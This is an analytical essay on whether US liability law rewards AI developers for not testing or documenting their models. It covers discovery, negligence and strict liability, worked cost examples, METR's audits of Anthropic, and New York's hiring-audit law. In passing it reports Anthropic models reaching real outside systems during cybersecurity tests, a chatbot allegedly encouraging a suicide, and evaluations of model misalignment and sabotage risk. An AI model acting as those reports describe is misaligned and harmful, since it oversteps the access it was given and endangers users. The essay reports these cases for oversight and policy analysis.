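# Do legal incentives reward AI developers for not documenting training and evaluation?

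## Training and evaluation records, and who can demand them

A company that trains an AI model decides which text and images to train it on, which to discard, which dangers to test for, and whether a bad test result should delay the launch. Many of those decisions leave written or electronic records. Regulators, auditors and people harmed by a model all have reason to want these records, because they can learn little from the finished model about how the developer built it or what the developer knew at release. In the United States, a jury may see the records too. A test result that lets an engineer fix a dangerous model can also help an injured person prove that the company knew of the danger. American law may therefore reward a developer for not running the test, or for not writing down the result.

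A record here means anything kept about training or evaluation, from a list of datasets to a memo on a release decision. The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer is a business that uses the model in its own product or decisions, such as an insurer that screens claims with it. Deployers usually know much less than developers about how the model was made.

### What there is to record

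Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first collect and filter an enormous body of text. They train the model to predict that text, then train it further on worked examples and its own graded attempts until it can hold a conversation and carry out tasks. During training they save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Before release, and often after it, they run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Once the model is on sale, the company's servers can log what users type and how the model responds.

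Each stage can produce records that answer questions an outsider could rarely settle by experimenting with the finished model.

| Record | Typical contents | What an outsider could learn from it and hardly anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and licences | Datasets, their origins, the terms of use | Whether a particular book or medical file went into training, and whether the company had permission |
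| Filtering decisions | What staff removed or kept, and why | Whether the company noticed harmful or private material and left it in |
| Training runs and checkpoints | Settings, scoring rules, saved copies of the unfinished model | When a bad tendency first appeared, and which change brought it on |
| Evaluation set-ups and results | Prompts, scoring methods, full results, including failed tests | Whether a test had already exposed the danger that later hurt someone |
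| Release decisions | Memos, minutes, sign-offs, dissents | Who knew of a risk, which fixes they considered and why they went ahead |
| Incident and usage logs | Conversations, the model's actions, complaints | What the model did to a particular person, and how many warnings came before |

Records of failed tests matter a good deal. If a developer tries five versions of a safety test and publishes only the one its model passed, the published result is accurate but misleads people about the model.

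Cen, Ismael and Zheng describe in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* how auditors examined the source code of FST, a DNA-matching program, and found that it ignored certain weakly informative stretches of DNA. The documentation did not disclose this choice, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A New Jersey appeals court heard this history before giving a defendant access to the code of a similar program, TrueAllele, in 2021. A California court had refused a request for TrueAllele's code in 2015, partly because patents and published articles already explained the program's method.

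Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the value of keeping logs. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Staff found the incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned some 481 million transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them, and found nothing else as serious.

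### Four ways to end up without a record

An outsider who asks for a test result and gets nothing could be looking at four quite different situations.

The developer may never have run the test. Then nobody has the answer, and no court order can bring an old result into being.

A developer may have run a test and written nothing down. For example, an engineer might get the model to give instructions for making a poison and mention it only to a colleague, leaving no record beyond their memories. Lawyers can question them both under oath, and auditors can interview them. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it drew on interviews with key employees as well as internal documents and written answers. But employees may forget what they learned or change jobs.

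A developer may have recorded a result and later deleted it, perhaps to hide it or because its systems delete old files every month. Canadian immigration officers used a tool called Chinook that displayed visa applicants' details in spreadsheets, which were deleted after a day. Cen and colleagues report that an applicant who challenged a refusal in court never got to see the spreadsheets.

A developer may also still have the record but withhold it from the public, an auditor or an opponent in court. Meta said it withheld the "data mixes" behind its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons. Writers suing the company over copyright alleged that it wanted to avoid scrutiny by the people whose work it had copied.

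Judges can order a party to hand over a record it is withholding. They can only partly remedy deletion, by penalising a party that loses evidence it had a duty to keep. They can do much less about a developer that did not test its model or did not document its work, unless a statute required it to.

### One claim against a chatbot developer

Suppose a man called Harris asks a chatbot whether he can take a cold remedy with his prescription. It wrongly tells him that he can. He takes both, spends a month in hospital, and sues the developer.

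Harris has the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, he must persuade the judge or jury that each part of his claim is more likely true than not, so he loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or absent. For the case to proceed, his opening complaint must also set out enough facts to make the claim plausible, at a point when most of the facts are on the developer's computers.

If he manages that, he reaches discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant evidence. Harris would ask for tests of the chatbot's medical answers, complaints from other users, and the memos behind the launch. In federal court his requests must be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, so the developer can object that a search would cost too much. Most viable claims settle before judgment, so an embarrassing document often affects the outcome by raising the settlement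 amount.

What Harris has to prove depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the developer is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts give heavy weight to whether a defendant broke a safety statute or fell short of industry standards, and that they usually refuse damages for unforeseeable harm. A test from March in which the chatbot got one drug question in ten wrong would give Harris nearly all the evidence he needs. Without it, he has to hire an expert to argue that a careful company would have tested.

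Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had taken all reasonable care. Harris would still have to show that the chatbot's answer caused his injury, but what the company knew in March would matter far less.

A developer's knowledge of a risk can also expose it to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and usually require malice or conscious disregard of a risk. A note in which a manager acknowledged the March result but approved the launch anyway to beat a competitor would help support them. The developer might try to withhold such material by claiming privilege, a rule that protects certain communications or documents from discovery. An email asking the company's lawyer for legal advice would normally qualify, but attaching the March test to that email would not make the test privileged.

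American courts have not settled which liability rule covers AI models, but negligence is the most likely. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that judges are slow to expand the list of "abnormally dangerous" activities that carry strict liability, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Under negligence, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

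Product liability is less predictable. It mixes strict and negligence-like standards and varies by state, and as of 2024, most courts that had faced the question did not treat software as a product. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot app proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. This early trial-court ruling does not bind other judges. More rulings are likely, since OpenAI alone had faced a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and other harms by August 2026.

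State attorneys general, like private plaintiffs, have legal force behind their requests. More than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What auditors can conclude

An auditor has no subpoena power, so unless a statute provides otherwise, it sees only what the developer agrees to show it. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 gives a fair idea of how much that limits an audit.

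Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every few months. The August edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, the company raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation using it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut passages from it, and did neither.

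Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

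Some of that doubt comes from the terms of access. A reviewer who has only the developer's written case can check whether the argument is consistent, but needs the underlying records to check whether the tests ran as described or what the abandoned ones looked like. Summaries can contain small errors as well as large ones. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it found that the company's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR accepted that report's conclusion too, but only because of evidence that had emerged since. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

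Testing a model from outside only partly makes up for missing records. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

The evaluators had fuller access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had judged in August that it had not yet reached that threshold. The two reviews covered different sections of the report, so the comparison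 is rough, but the evaluators disagreed with Anthropic much more specifically when they had fuller access.

METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists need not take their judgment on trust. She also thinks that talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify and much of the evidence does not yet exist.

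Anthropic announced the access arrangement behind the November work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

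The arrangement is voluntary. Before Anthropic had published its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that the two organisations' staff are too close socially for METR to count as independent. The November findings suggest that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but they don't address the objection about revocation. An auditor who depends on an invitation can examine only the records a developer has chosen to keep and share, and only while the invitation lasts.

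### The privatization of proof

Plaintiffs can ask a judge to order a developer to hand over records, but many still fail to get them. According to Cen and colleagues, courts require plaintiffs to explain why the evidence is necessary before the developer has to produce it, which is hard to do without having seen it. Developers also object that producing the records would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy, or require too large a search.

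The New York Times's copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI has involved all of these. OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data for their articles. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on this, the search results stored on one machine were lost. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper handling of the system. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny a long list of facts about its data, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million separate requests. The method that eventually emerged matches web addresses and runs of six words, and it can miss an article that someone paraphrased or reposted elsewhere.

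Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, the documentation, post-release logs, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running and testing models. A plaintiff who wins access to a model can do little with it without an expert or the hardware to run it. Cen and colleagues call the result "privatization of proof", a shift of effective authority from courts to the private companies that control the evidence.

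Their remedy is a three-step test for judges. A judge would begin by asking whether the plaintiff is unable to prove the claim with the access he has, and would be able to prove it with the developer's. If so, the judge compares two ratios, and favours the request if

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access.

Benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access on his own. Risk is the money the developer could lose by granting access, weighted by how likely the loss is. Minimum access is the least that would let the plaintiff reproduce what he is suing over. For Harris, that might be his own chat log and enough use of the model to repeat his question. In the last step, the developer may propose a substitute that serves the same purpose at less risk. It may also refuse access and accept an adverse inference,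 a finding that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

The paper draws on selected disputes, several of them about DNA software or government tools, so it cannot establish how often good claims fail for lack of records. Some claims don't need those records. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Harris's chat log might also be enough, at least to show what the chatbot told him.

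The test also helps little against a developer that made no record. If the company never checked its chatbot's drug advice, Harris could see every file it owns and still be unable to prove that it knew the advice was dangerous, so a request aimed at proving knowledge fails at the first step. He might ask instead for the model and enough computing power to run the tests himself, since Cen and colleagues think most kinds of access can substitute for one another. He could then measure how often the chatbot gets drug questions wrong, but a claim for punitive damages depends on what people at the company believed when they released it, which the tests would not reveal.

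## Why a missing record can cost a developer less than a damaging one

Harris may win less from a company that never tested its chatbot's drug advice than from one that ran the test, found the problem and wrote it down. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that lawsuits can therefore discourage AI developers from investigating the dangers of their own models. Legal scholars have made similar arguments about other dangerous products since at least the 1990s. The argument has four premises:

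1. Records help plaintiffs prove what a developer knew and what caused the harm.
2. Proof that the developer knew of a danger raises the damages.
3. Courts and regulators rarely penalise a developer for a record it never made.
4. Developers respond to the costs they expect to bear.

Where all four hold, a developer can save money by not testing, or by testing and writing nothing down.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks lawsuits are only part of the cause. A company that finds a danger in its product already risks bad publicity and scrutiny, and lawsuits add to that risk. One worrying result also gives the company a reason not to investigate further.

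He expects the effect to be stronger in AI than in most industries. Federal agencies can demand tests or reports from the makers of chemicals, cars and consumer products, and he says AI developers face no comparable regime. That slightly overstates the gap, since he notes elsewhere that California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols. Ignorance may also do more damage in AI, because most of the expertise is inside a few companies and everyone else depends on them to find out whether a model might evade human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

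### What plaintiffs cannot prove without records

The closest precedent is the law on toxic chemicals. Someone who develops cancer decades after working with a solvent has to show that the solvent more likely than not caused it. Courts differ over how much scientific evidence they require, but according to *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997), they all require some research showing that the product can cause that kind of injury. The manufacturer is best placed to do this research. A manufacturer that does none gains what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance", because government laboratories are unlikely to do the research instead, and without it the claim fails before anyone asks whether the manufacturer was careful.

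Some gaps in the evidence are nobody's fault. Researchers cannot deliberately expose people to a suspected carcinogen, so they must estimate how far results from animals apply to humans. Other gaps exist only because nobody paid for a study. Wagner objects that courts hold both kinds of gap against plaintiffs, even though the manufacturer could have closed many of the gaps at reasonable expense.

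Ramakrishnan also cites Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), which explains why a corporation might rationally conclude that testing and disclosure are against its interests. Berger would no longer require plaintiffs to prove general causation, which means showing that a substance can cause a disease, as distinct from showing that it did so in one patient.

Wagner limits her argument to latent harms, which appear long after exposure and could have many causes. She accepts that it may not hold for injuries that appear at once, or for rare diseases linked to a single substance. Her argument may therefore fit some AI harms better than others. Harris fell ill soon after following the chatbot's advice, and his chat log records that advice, so he can probably prove causation without the company's test results. A user whose depression slowly deepens over a year with a companion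 chatbot is much closer to Wagner's cancer patient. To show that the chatbot makes depression worse, he would need data on thousands of users, and the developer may be the only one who has it.

Even Harris has a further problem if he sues for negligence, because he must prove causation. After proving that a careful company would have tested the drug advice, he must also show that the test would have exposed the error and that the company would then have fixed the chatbot or held it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI models are so opaque that plaintiffs will often fail to prove causation. If he is right, a developer that skips a test benefits in two ways. The plaintiff has no result to show the jury, and can only guess at what the result would have been.

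Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules on causation when they would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, for instance, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), holding that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. A developer would have much less to gain from not testing a chatbot if a court applied the same reasoning.

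### What ignorance costs

Proof that a company knew of a danger supports punitive damages. In practice, it also tends to increase what juries award for pain and suffering, because jurors respond to how badly the defendant behaved. But Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would also invite punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. A company can be reckless without knowing about any particular fault if it knows that it is selling something it does not understand.

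Whether a company is penalised for a missing test depends heavily on regulation. Wagner wrote in 1997 that there was no toxicity research on more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. She draws on a 1984 National Research Council study, in which investigators could make at least a partial assessment of the health hazards of 92% of drugs and 94% of pesticides, both extensively regulated for safety, but of only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. The makers of all these products could be sued, so the threat of lawsuits alone was evidently not enough to make most chemical companies test. The figures are weaker evidence that liability discouraged testing, because a company with no legal duty to test might also have skipped the work simply to save money.

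Regulation can add to the problem if it requires companies to report what they know but not to find out. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that volunteered worrying research could expect the Environmental Protection Agency to demand more tests or consider restrictions, while a company with nothing to report would probably escape attention. Only about 17% of the notices that manufacturers filed before making new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. Wagner (2004) later argued that environmental law in general fails to require companies to assess the harm they may be doing and then penalises those that do with more regulation.

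Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the remaining premise, that developers respond to expected cost, is a simplification. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume either that the leading AI companies are purely self-interested or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for security incidents in 2026 and published what it found, which would be hard to explain if it cared only about lawsuits. But the argument only requires that expected cost change some decisions, and even a manager who wants a safe product may drop a test because the company's lawyers dislike it.

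### The price of a test

Some invented figures show how the incentive works. Before launch, the company behind Harris's chatbot is deciding whether to test its advice on drug combinations. It puts the chance of a serious hazard at 20%. If the hazard exists and nobody fixes it, the chatbot will do $500 million of harm to users, who will sue together. Without any test results to rely on, they will win 20% of the time. The company's expected liability if it does not test is

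20% × $500m × 20% = $20m.

The test costs $10 million. If it finds the hazard, the company can remove it completely for another $60 million, but it cannot fix what it has not found. The expected cost of testing is therefore

$10m + 20% × $60m = $22m.

The company saves $2 million by not testing. The expected harm is 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, and users can expect to recover only a fifth of that. For society as a whole, spending $22 million to prevent that harm would have been well worth it.

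The company's decision is close. If users won 22% of the time, it would be indifferent between testing and not testing, and if they won 25% of the time, testing would save it $3 million. A modest change in the law could therefore change the decision. Ramakrishnan suggests, for example, that a plaintiff who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned should be able to reach a jury without further proof of carelessness.

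In the example so far, the company has had no reason to fear a record of the test, because a complete fix would have left nobody to sue. It skips the test only because injured users would usually lose their lawsuits. Now suppose that the hazard exists and the best available fix would only halve the harm, to $250 million. A jury might read the test report as notice, meaning proof that the company knew of the danger and launched anyway, or as proof of care.

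| What the company did | Harm to users | Users' chance of winning | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no test and fixed nothing | $500m | 20% | $100m |
| Tested and halved the harm, but kept no record | $250m | 20% | $50m |
| Tested, halved the harm and kept a record, which the jury reads as notice | $250m | 50% | $125m |
| Tested, halved the harm and kept a record, which the jury reads as care | $250m | 10% | $25m |

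A company that halves the harm and documents its work could thus face an expected liability of $125 million, which is $25 million more than if it had never tested. It would also have paid for the test and the fix.

The company cannot know in advance how a jury will read the report. If it puts the chance of the hostile reading at *q*, its expected liability is $25 million + *q* × $100 million with the record, compared with $50 million without it. Keeping the record is better for the company only if *q* is below 25%. If a jury that reads the report as notice and finds for the users also awards punitive damages equal to the compensation, the hostile reading costs $250 million. Keeping the record is then better for the company only if *q* is below about 11%.

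The table probably understates the users' chance of winning against the company that tested and kept no record. That chance should be somewhat above 20%, because the company's engineers know what they found and may have to testify. The company that ran no test has no such witnesses. If record-keeping is risky, then not testing at all may be safer for a company than testing without keeping records, and that is worse for the public because nobody learns about the hazard.

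### Whether strict liability would help

Replacing negligence with strict liability might solve this problem, because a company would then gain little from hiding what it knew. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) formalises the idea with a model of a company that does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out for a fixed price, for example by paying for laboratory tests. According to the summary in *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), strict liability leads the company to buy the information when that is worthwhile for society, and then to take the right amount of care.

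Under the invented figures, if users could always recover their losses, the company would expect to pay $100 million without a test and $22 million with one. The costs to society are the same, so the company would choose to test, the less expensive option for both.

Under negligence law, whether a company benefits from not testing depends on the standard the court compares its behaviour with. Either of two standards removes the benefit. A court can hold the company liable if it investigated too little or took too few precautions. Or it can compare the company's precautions with those it would have taken if it had gathered all the information worth gathering.

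The incentive to test breaks down if the court asks only whether the company took sensible precautions given what it actually knew, because a company can then escape liability by never testing and so never learning of a hazard. Judging the company with perfect hindsight can instead make a test worth more to the company than to the public, because a company that has tested and taken proper care owes nothing for the harm that remains. Suppose the test cost $60 million and the $60 million fix only halved the harm. The company would spend an expected $72 million to avoid $100 million in expected liability, but testing and fixing would prevent only $50 million of expected harm.

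Under American negligence law, a company can be liable for risks it knew about or should have known about. In principle, this standard is closer to the liability rules that work than to the one that rewards ignorance, but courts may not apply the "should have known" part reliably.

Wagner's more basic objection is that Shavell wrongly assumes plaintiffs can get information from other sources and win without the manufacturer's research. Even under strict liability, plaintiffs must prove causation. If the chatbot's users could do that 60% of the time without the company's test, its expected liability would be $60 million and it would pay the $22 million. If they could do so only 10% of the time, its expected liability would be $10 million and it would not pay. Shavell's result and Wagner's argument are compatible, because strict liability encourages testing where victims can prove what harmed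 them without the defendant's help and does much less to encourage it where they cannot.

Goeschl and Pfrommer question a different assumption, that a company can find out whether a product is dangerous before selling it. With genetically modified crops, or tiny engineered particles in cosmetics, much of the evidence comes from use. In their model, everyone can see that evidence. A carefully designed negligence rule can then sometimes do better than strict liability, because it allows enough early use for society to learn whether the technology is dangerous.

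Chatbots fit neither model exactly. Their developers, like the makers of new crops, learn a great deal from use after release, but the evidence often reaches chatbot developers first, in logs that outsiders cannot see. If developers do not keep those logs, society may bear the risk of the release and learn very little from it.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial cure "at most", because evidence of bad behaviour would still expose a developer to punitive damages and large awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

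He also argues that strict liability could worsen one part of the problem by giving developers more reason to avoid creating evidence of causation. A plaintiff with good evidence of causation may still lose a negligence case without proof that the developer was careless, but the same evidence may be enough to win under strict liability.

His example is a developer choosing between publishing its model's weights and selling access through its own servers, which can log what customers do. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can use them to run the model. Publishing them carries a greater risk of misuse. If a criminal downloads the model and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the developer has no log of that use, and the hospital may be unable to show which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier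 form of release. The same incentive exists under negligence, but there the developer must also consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

Suppose such an attack does $500 million of damage. The hospital can prove which model was responsible 80% of the time if the developer kept the model on its servers and has logs, and 20% of the time if the developer published the weights and has none. Under strict liability, the developer can expect to pay $400 million if it kept the model on its servers and $100 million if it published the weights, so publishing saves it $300 million. Under negligence, the hospital must also prove that the developer was careless. Suppose a jury would find that it was half the time if it kept the model on its servers, and 90% of the time if it published the weights. The expected payments are then $200 million and $90 million, so publishing still saves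 the developer $110 million.

This comparison assumes that an attack is equally likely whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them. Strict liability gives the developer some reason not to publish, because it pays for every additional attack that victims can trace to it. Ramakrishnan does not mention this in the example. With these figures, publishing would cost the developer more than keeping the weights if it made attacks over four times as likely under strict liability, or a little over twice as likely under negligence. Ramakrishnan's conclusion still holds, but the two rules differ only in degree.

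Strict liability also gives a developer less reason to document its precautions, because proof of care no longer defeats a claim for compensation and the most favourable row in the table mostly stops applying. Plaintiffs, too, have less reason to search a company's files for evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan notes that such searches have helped bring about car recalls. He does not think this benefit justifies making injured people prove more than they fairly should, and he points out that they still have a reason to search because they may win punitive damages.

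Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that strict liability can give a seller a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It can also give the seller a reason to test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. Either way, the public doesn't get a reliable account of what the seller knew.

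Ramakrishnan argues that any rule that makes developers pay compensation, including negligence and strict liability, will tend to discourage some investigation. He concludes that governments must require developers to investigate their models' risks and let independent bodies check that they do.

### Records as a defence

The main objection to the whole argument is that records can also help a developer win its case. A company accused of carelessness will want to show what it tested, what it found and what it changed. Without records, it would have to rely mostly on its employees' recollections, which a jury may not believe.

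The defence is especially valuable when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, proof of reasonable care might save it. Its lawyers can then tell executives that good testing helps protect the company, an argument they would largely lose under strict liability.

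In every case Ramakrishnan found where an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. A leading example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025 by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself.

Much of the complaint Ramakrishnan describes concerns testing. It alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by a day. OpenAI therefore "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", according to the complaint, and Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour.

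OpenAI answered an amended version of the complaint in November 2025. It said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with state-of-the-art tests concerning users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. No court had yet decided whether the testing was adequate.

The case shows why a developer cannot assume that less testing means less liability. The family's lawyers are using the shortness of the testing as evidence of carelessness, while OpenAI is relying on the tests it ran. If it had run none, the lawyers would have had a simpler argument and OpenAI would have had no tests to cite. The two sides are in effect arguing over which of the last two rows in the invented example's table applies.

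A developer could rely more easily on this defence if it could predict which row it would end up in. Wagner describes chemical manufacturers facing the same uncertainty. Some courts excused a manufacturer whose research had been "state of the art" if only later scientific advances revealed the danger. But plaintiffs could often choose to sue in a state that did not recognise the defence, and a state's own courts could change course. New Jersey's supreme court allowed it in a drug case in 1984 and refused to apply it in an asbestos case two years later. A manufacturer whose testing fell slightly short lost the protection altogether, and plaintiffs could then use its research against it. A quarter of a century later, Wagner (2022) was still arguing, in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, that liability rules needed to make corporations investigate what they had deliberately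 left unknown.

The reply also works better for some records than for others. A developer has good reason to keep a report showing that its model passed a test, and may publish it. It has much less reason to keep a report of a failure that it only partly fixed, or an engineer's memo arguing for delay. If the company in the example could tell how a jury would read each report before anyone wrote it, it would minimise its expected liability by writing up only the favourable ones. If favourable and damaging reports were equally likely, that liability would be $75 million if it recorded everything, $50 million if it recorded nothing, and $37.5 million if it recorded selectively.

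In practice, few people can predict a jury that well, and a file containing only favourable findings may look suspicious. But the calculation explains how a developer could value its records highly as a defence and still discourage staff from writing down the findings outsiders most need.

Even a safety procedure can produce evidence against the developer. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit filed in California in December 2025, the bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". Without the board, the bank could have faulted the companies for not having one, but it would have had no approval to cite as evidence of what Microsoft knew.

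## Evidence that firms avoid records for legal reasons

A company that avoids a record for legal reasons is unlikely to write down why, so the behaviour Wagner and Ramakrishnan predict is hard to observe. Much of the evidence comes from outside AI development: employers that use hiring software, hacked companies, and research on social media. Some of the evidence shows plainly that lawyers influenced what staff wrote, and some concerns companies that train AI models, but hardly any does both.

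### New York City's hiring audits

The best-studied example involving AI is Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023. It applies to employers that use software to score or screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex and race, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates about the software. Most of these employers lease the software, and the law places no duties on the companies that build it.

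The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using software with a low one. But federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 therefore complies with the city's law but gives rejected applicants evidence they can use in a federal lawsuit.

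For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job-seeker would. The students searched for up to half an hour per employer in the autumn of 2023. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The researchers do not conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law by posting no audit. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law does not cover them, since it applies only when the software's output replaces human judgment, overrules it or outweighs every other factor. Two employers can use the same product and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer might also be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, have sent its notice by email, or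 have posted its audit where nobody could find it. It might also have finished an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky.

All of these look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

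Wright and colleagues think employers have a strong financial reason to avoid an audit. The top fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and they argue that a discrimination case can cost much more. But one case they cite gives this comparison little support, because iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, settled with the federal government for $365,000, less than a year of fines at the top rate. The law is also unclear about whether the fine applies per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

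The incentive looks stronger when an employer considers how likely a fine is. If it estimates a 2% chance of paying the full $547,500, its expected fine is $10,950. Posting a bad ratio would have a higher expected cost if it raised the chance of an iTutorGroup-sized settlement by more than three percentage points.

Employers had good reason to think a fine was unlikely. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes a department spokesperson as saying it had received no complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner told the city council that complaints were still few, and that her agency was not expert in AI or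 discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

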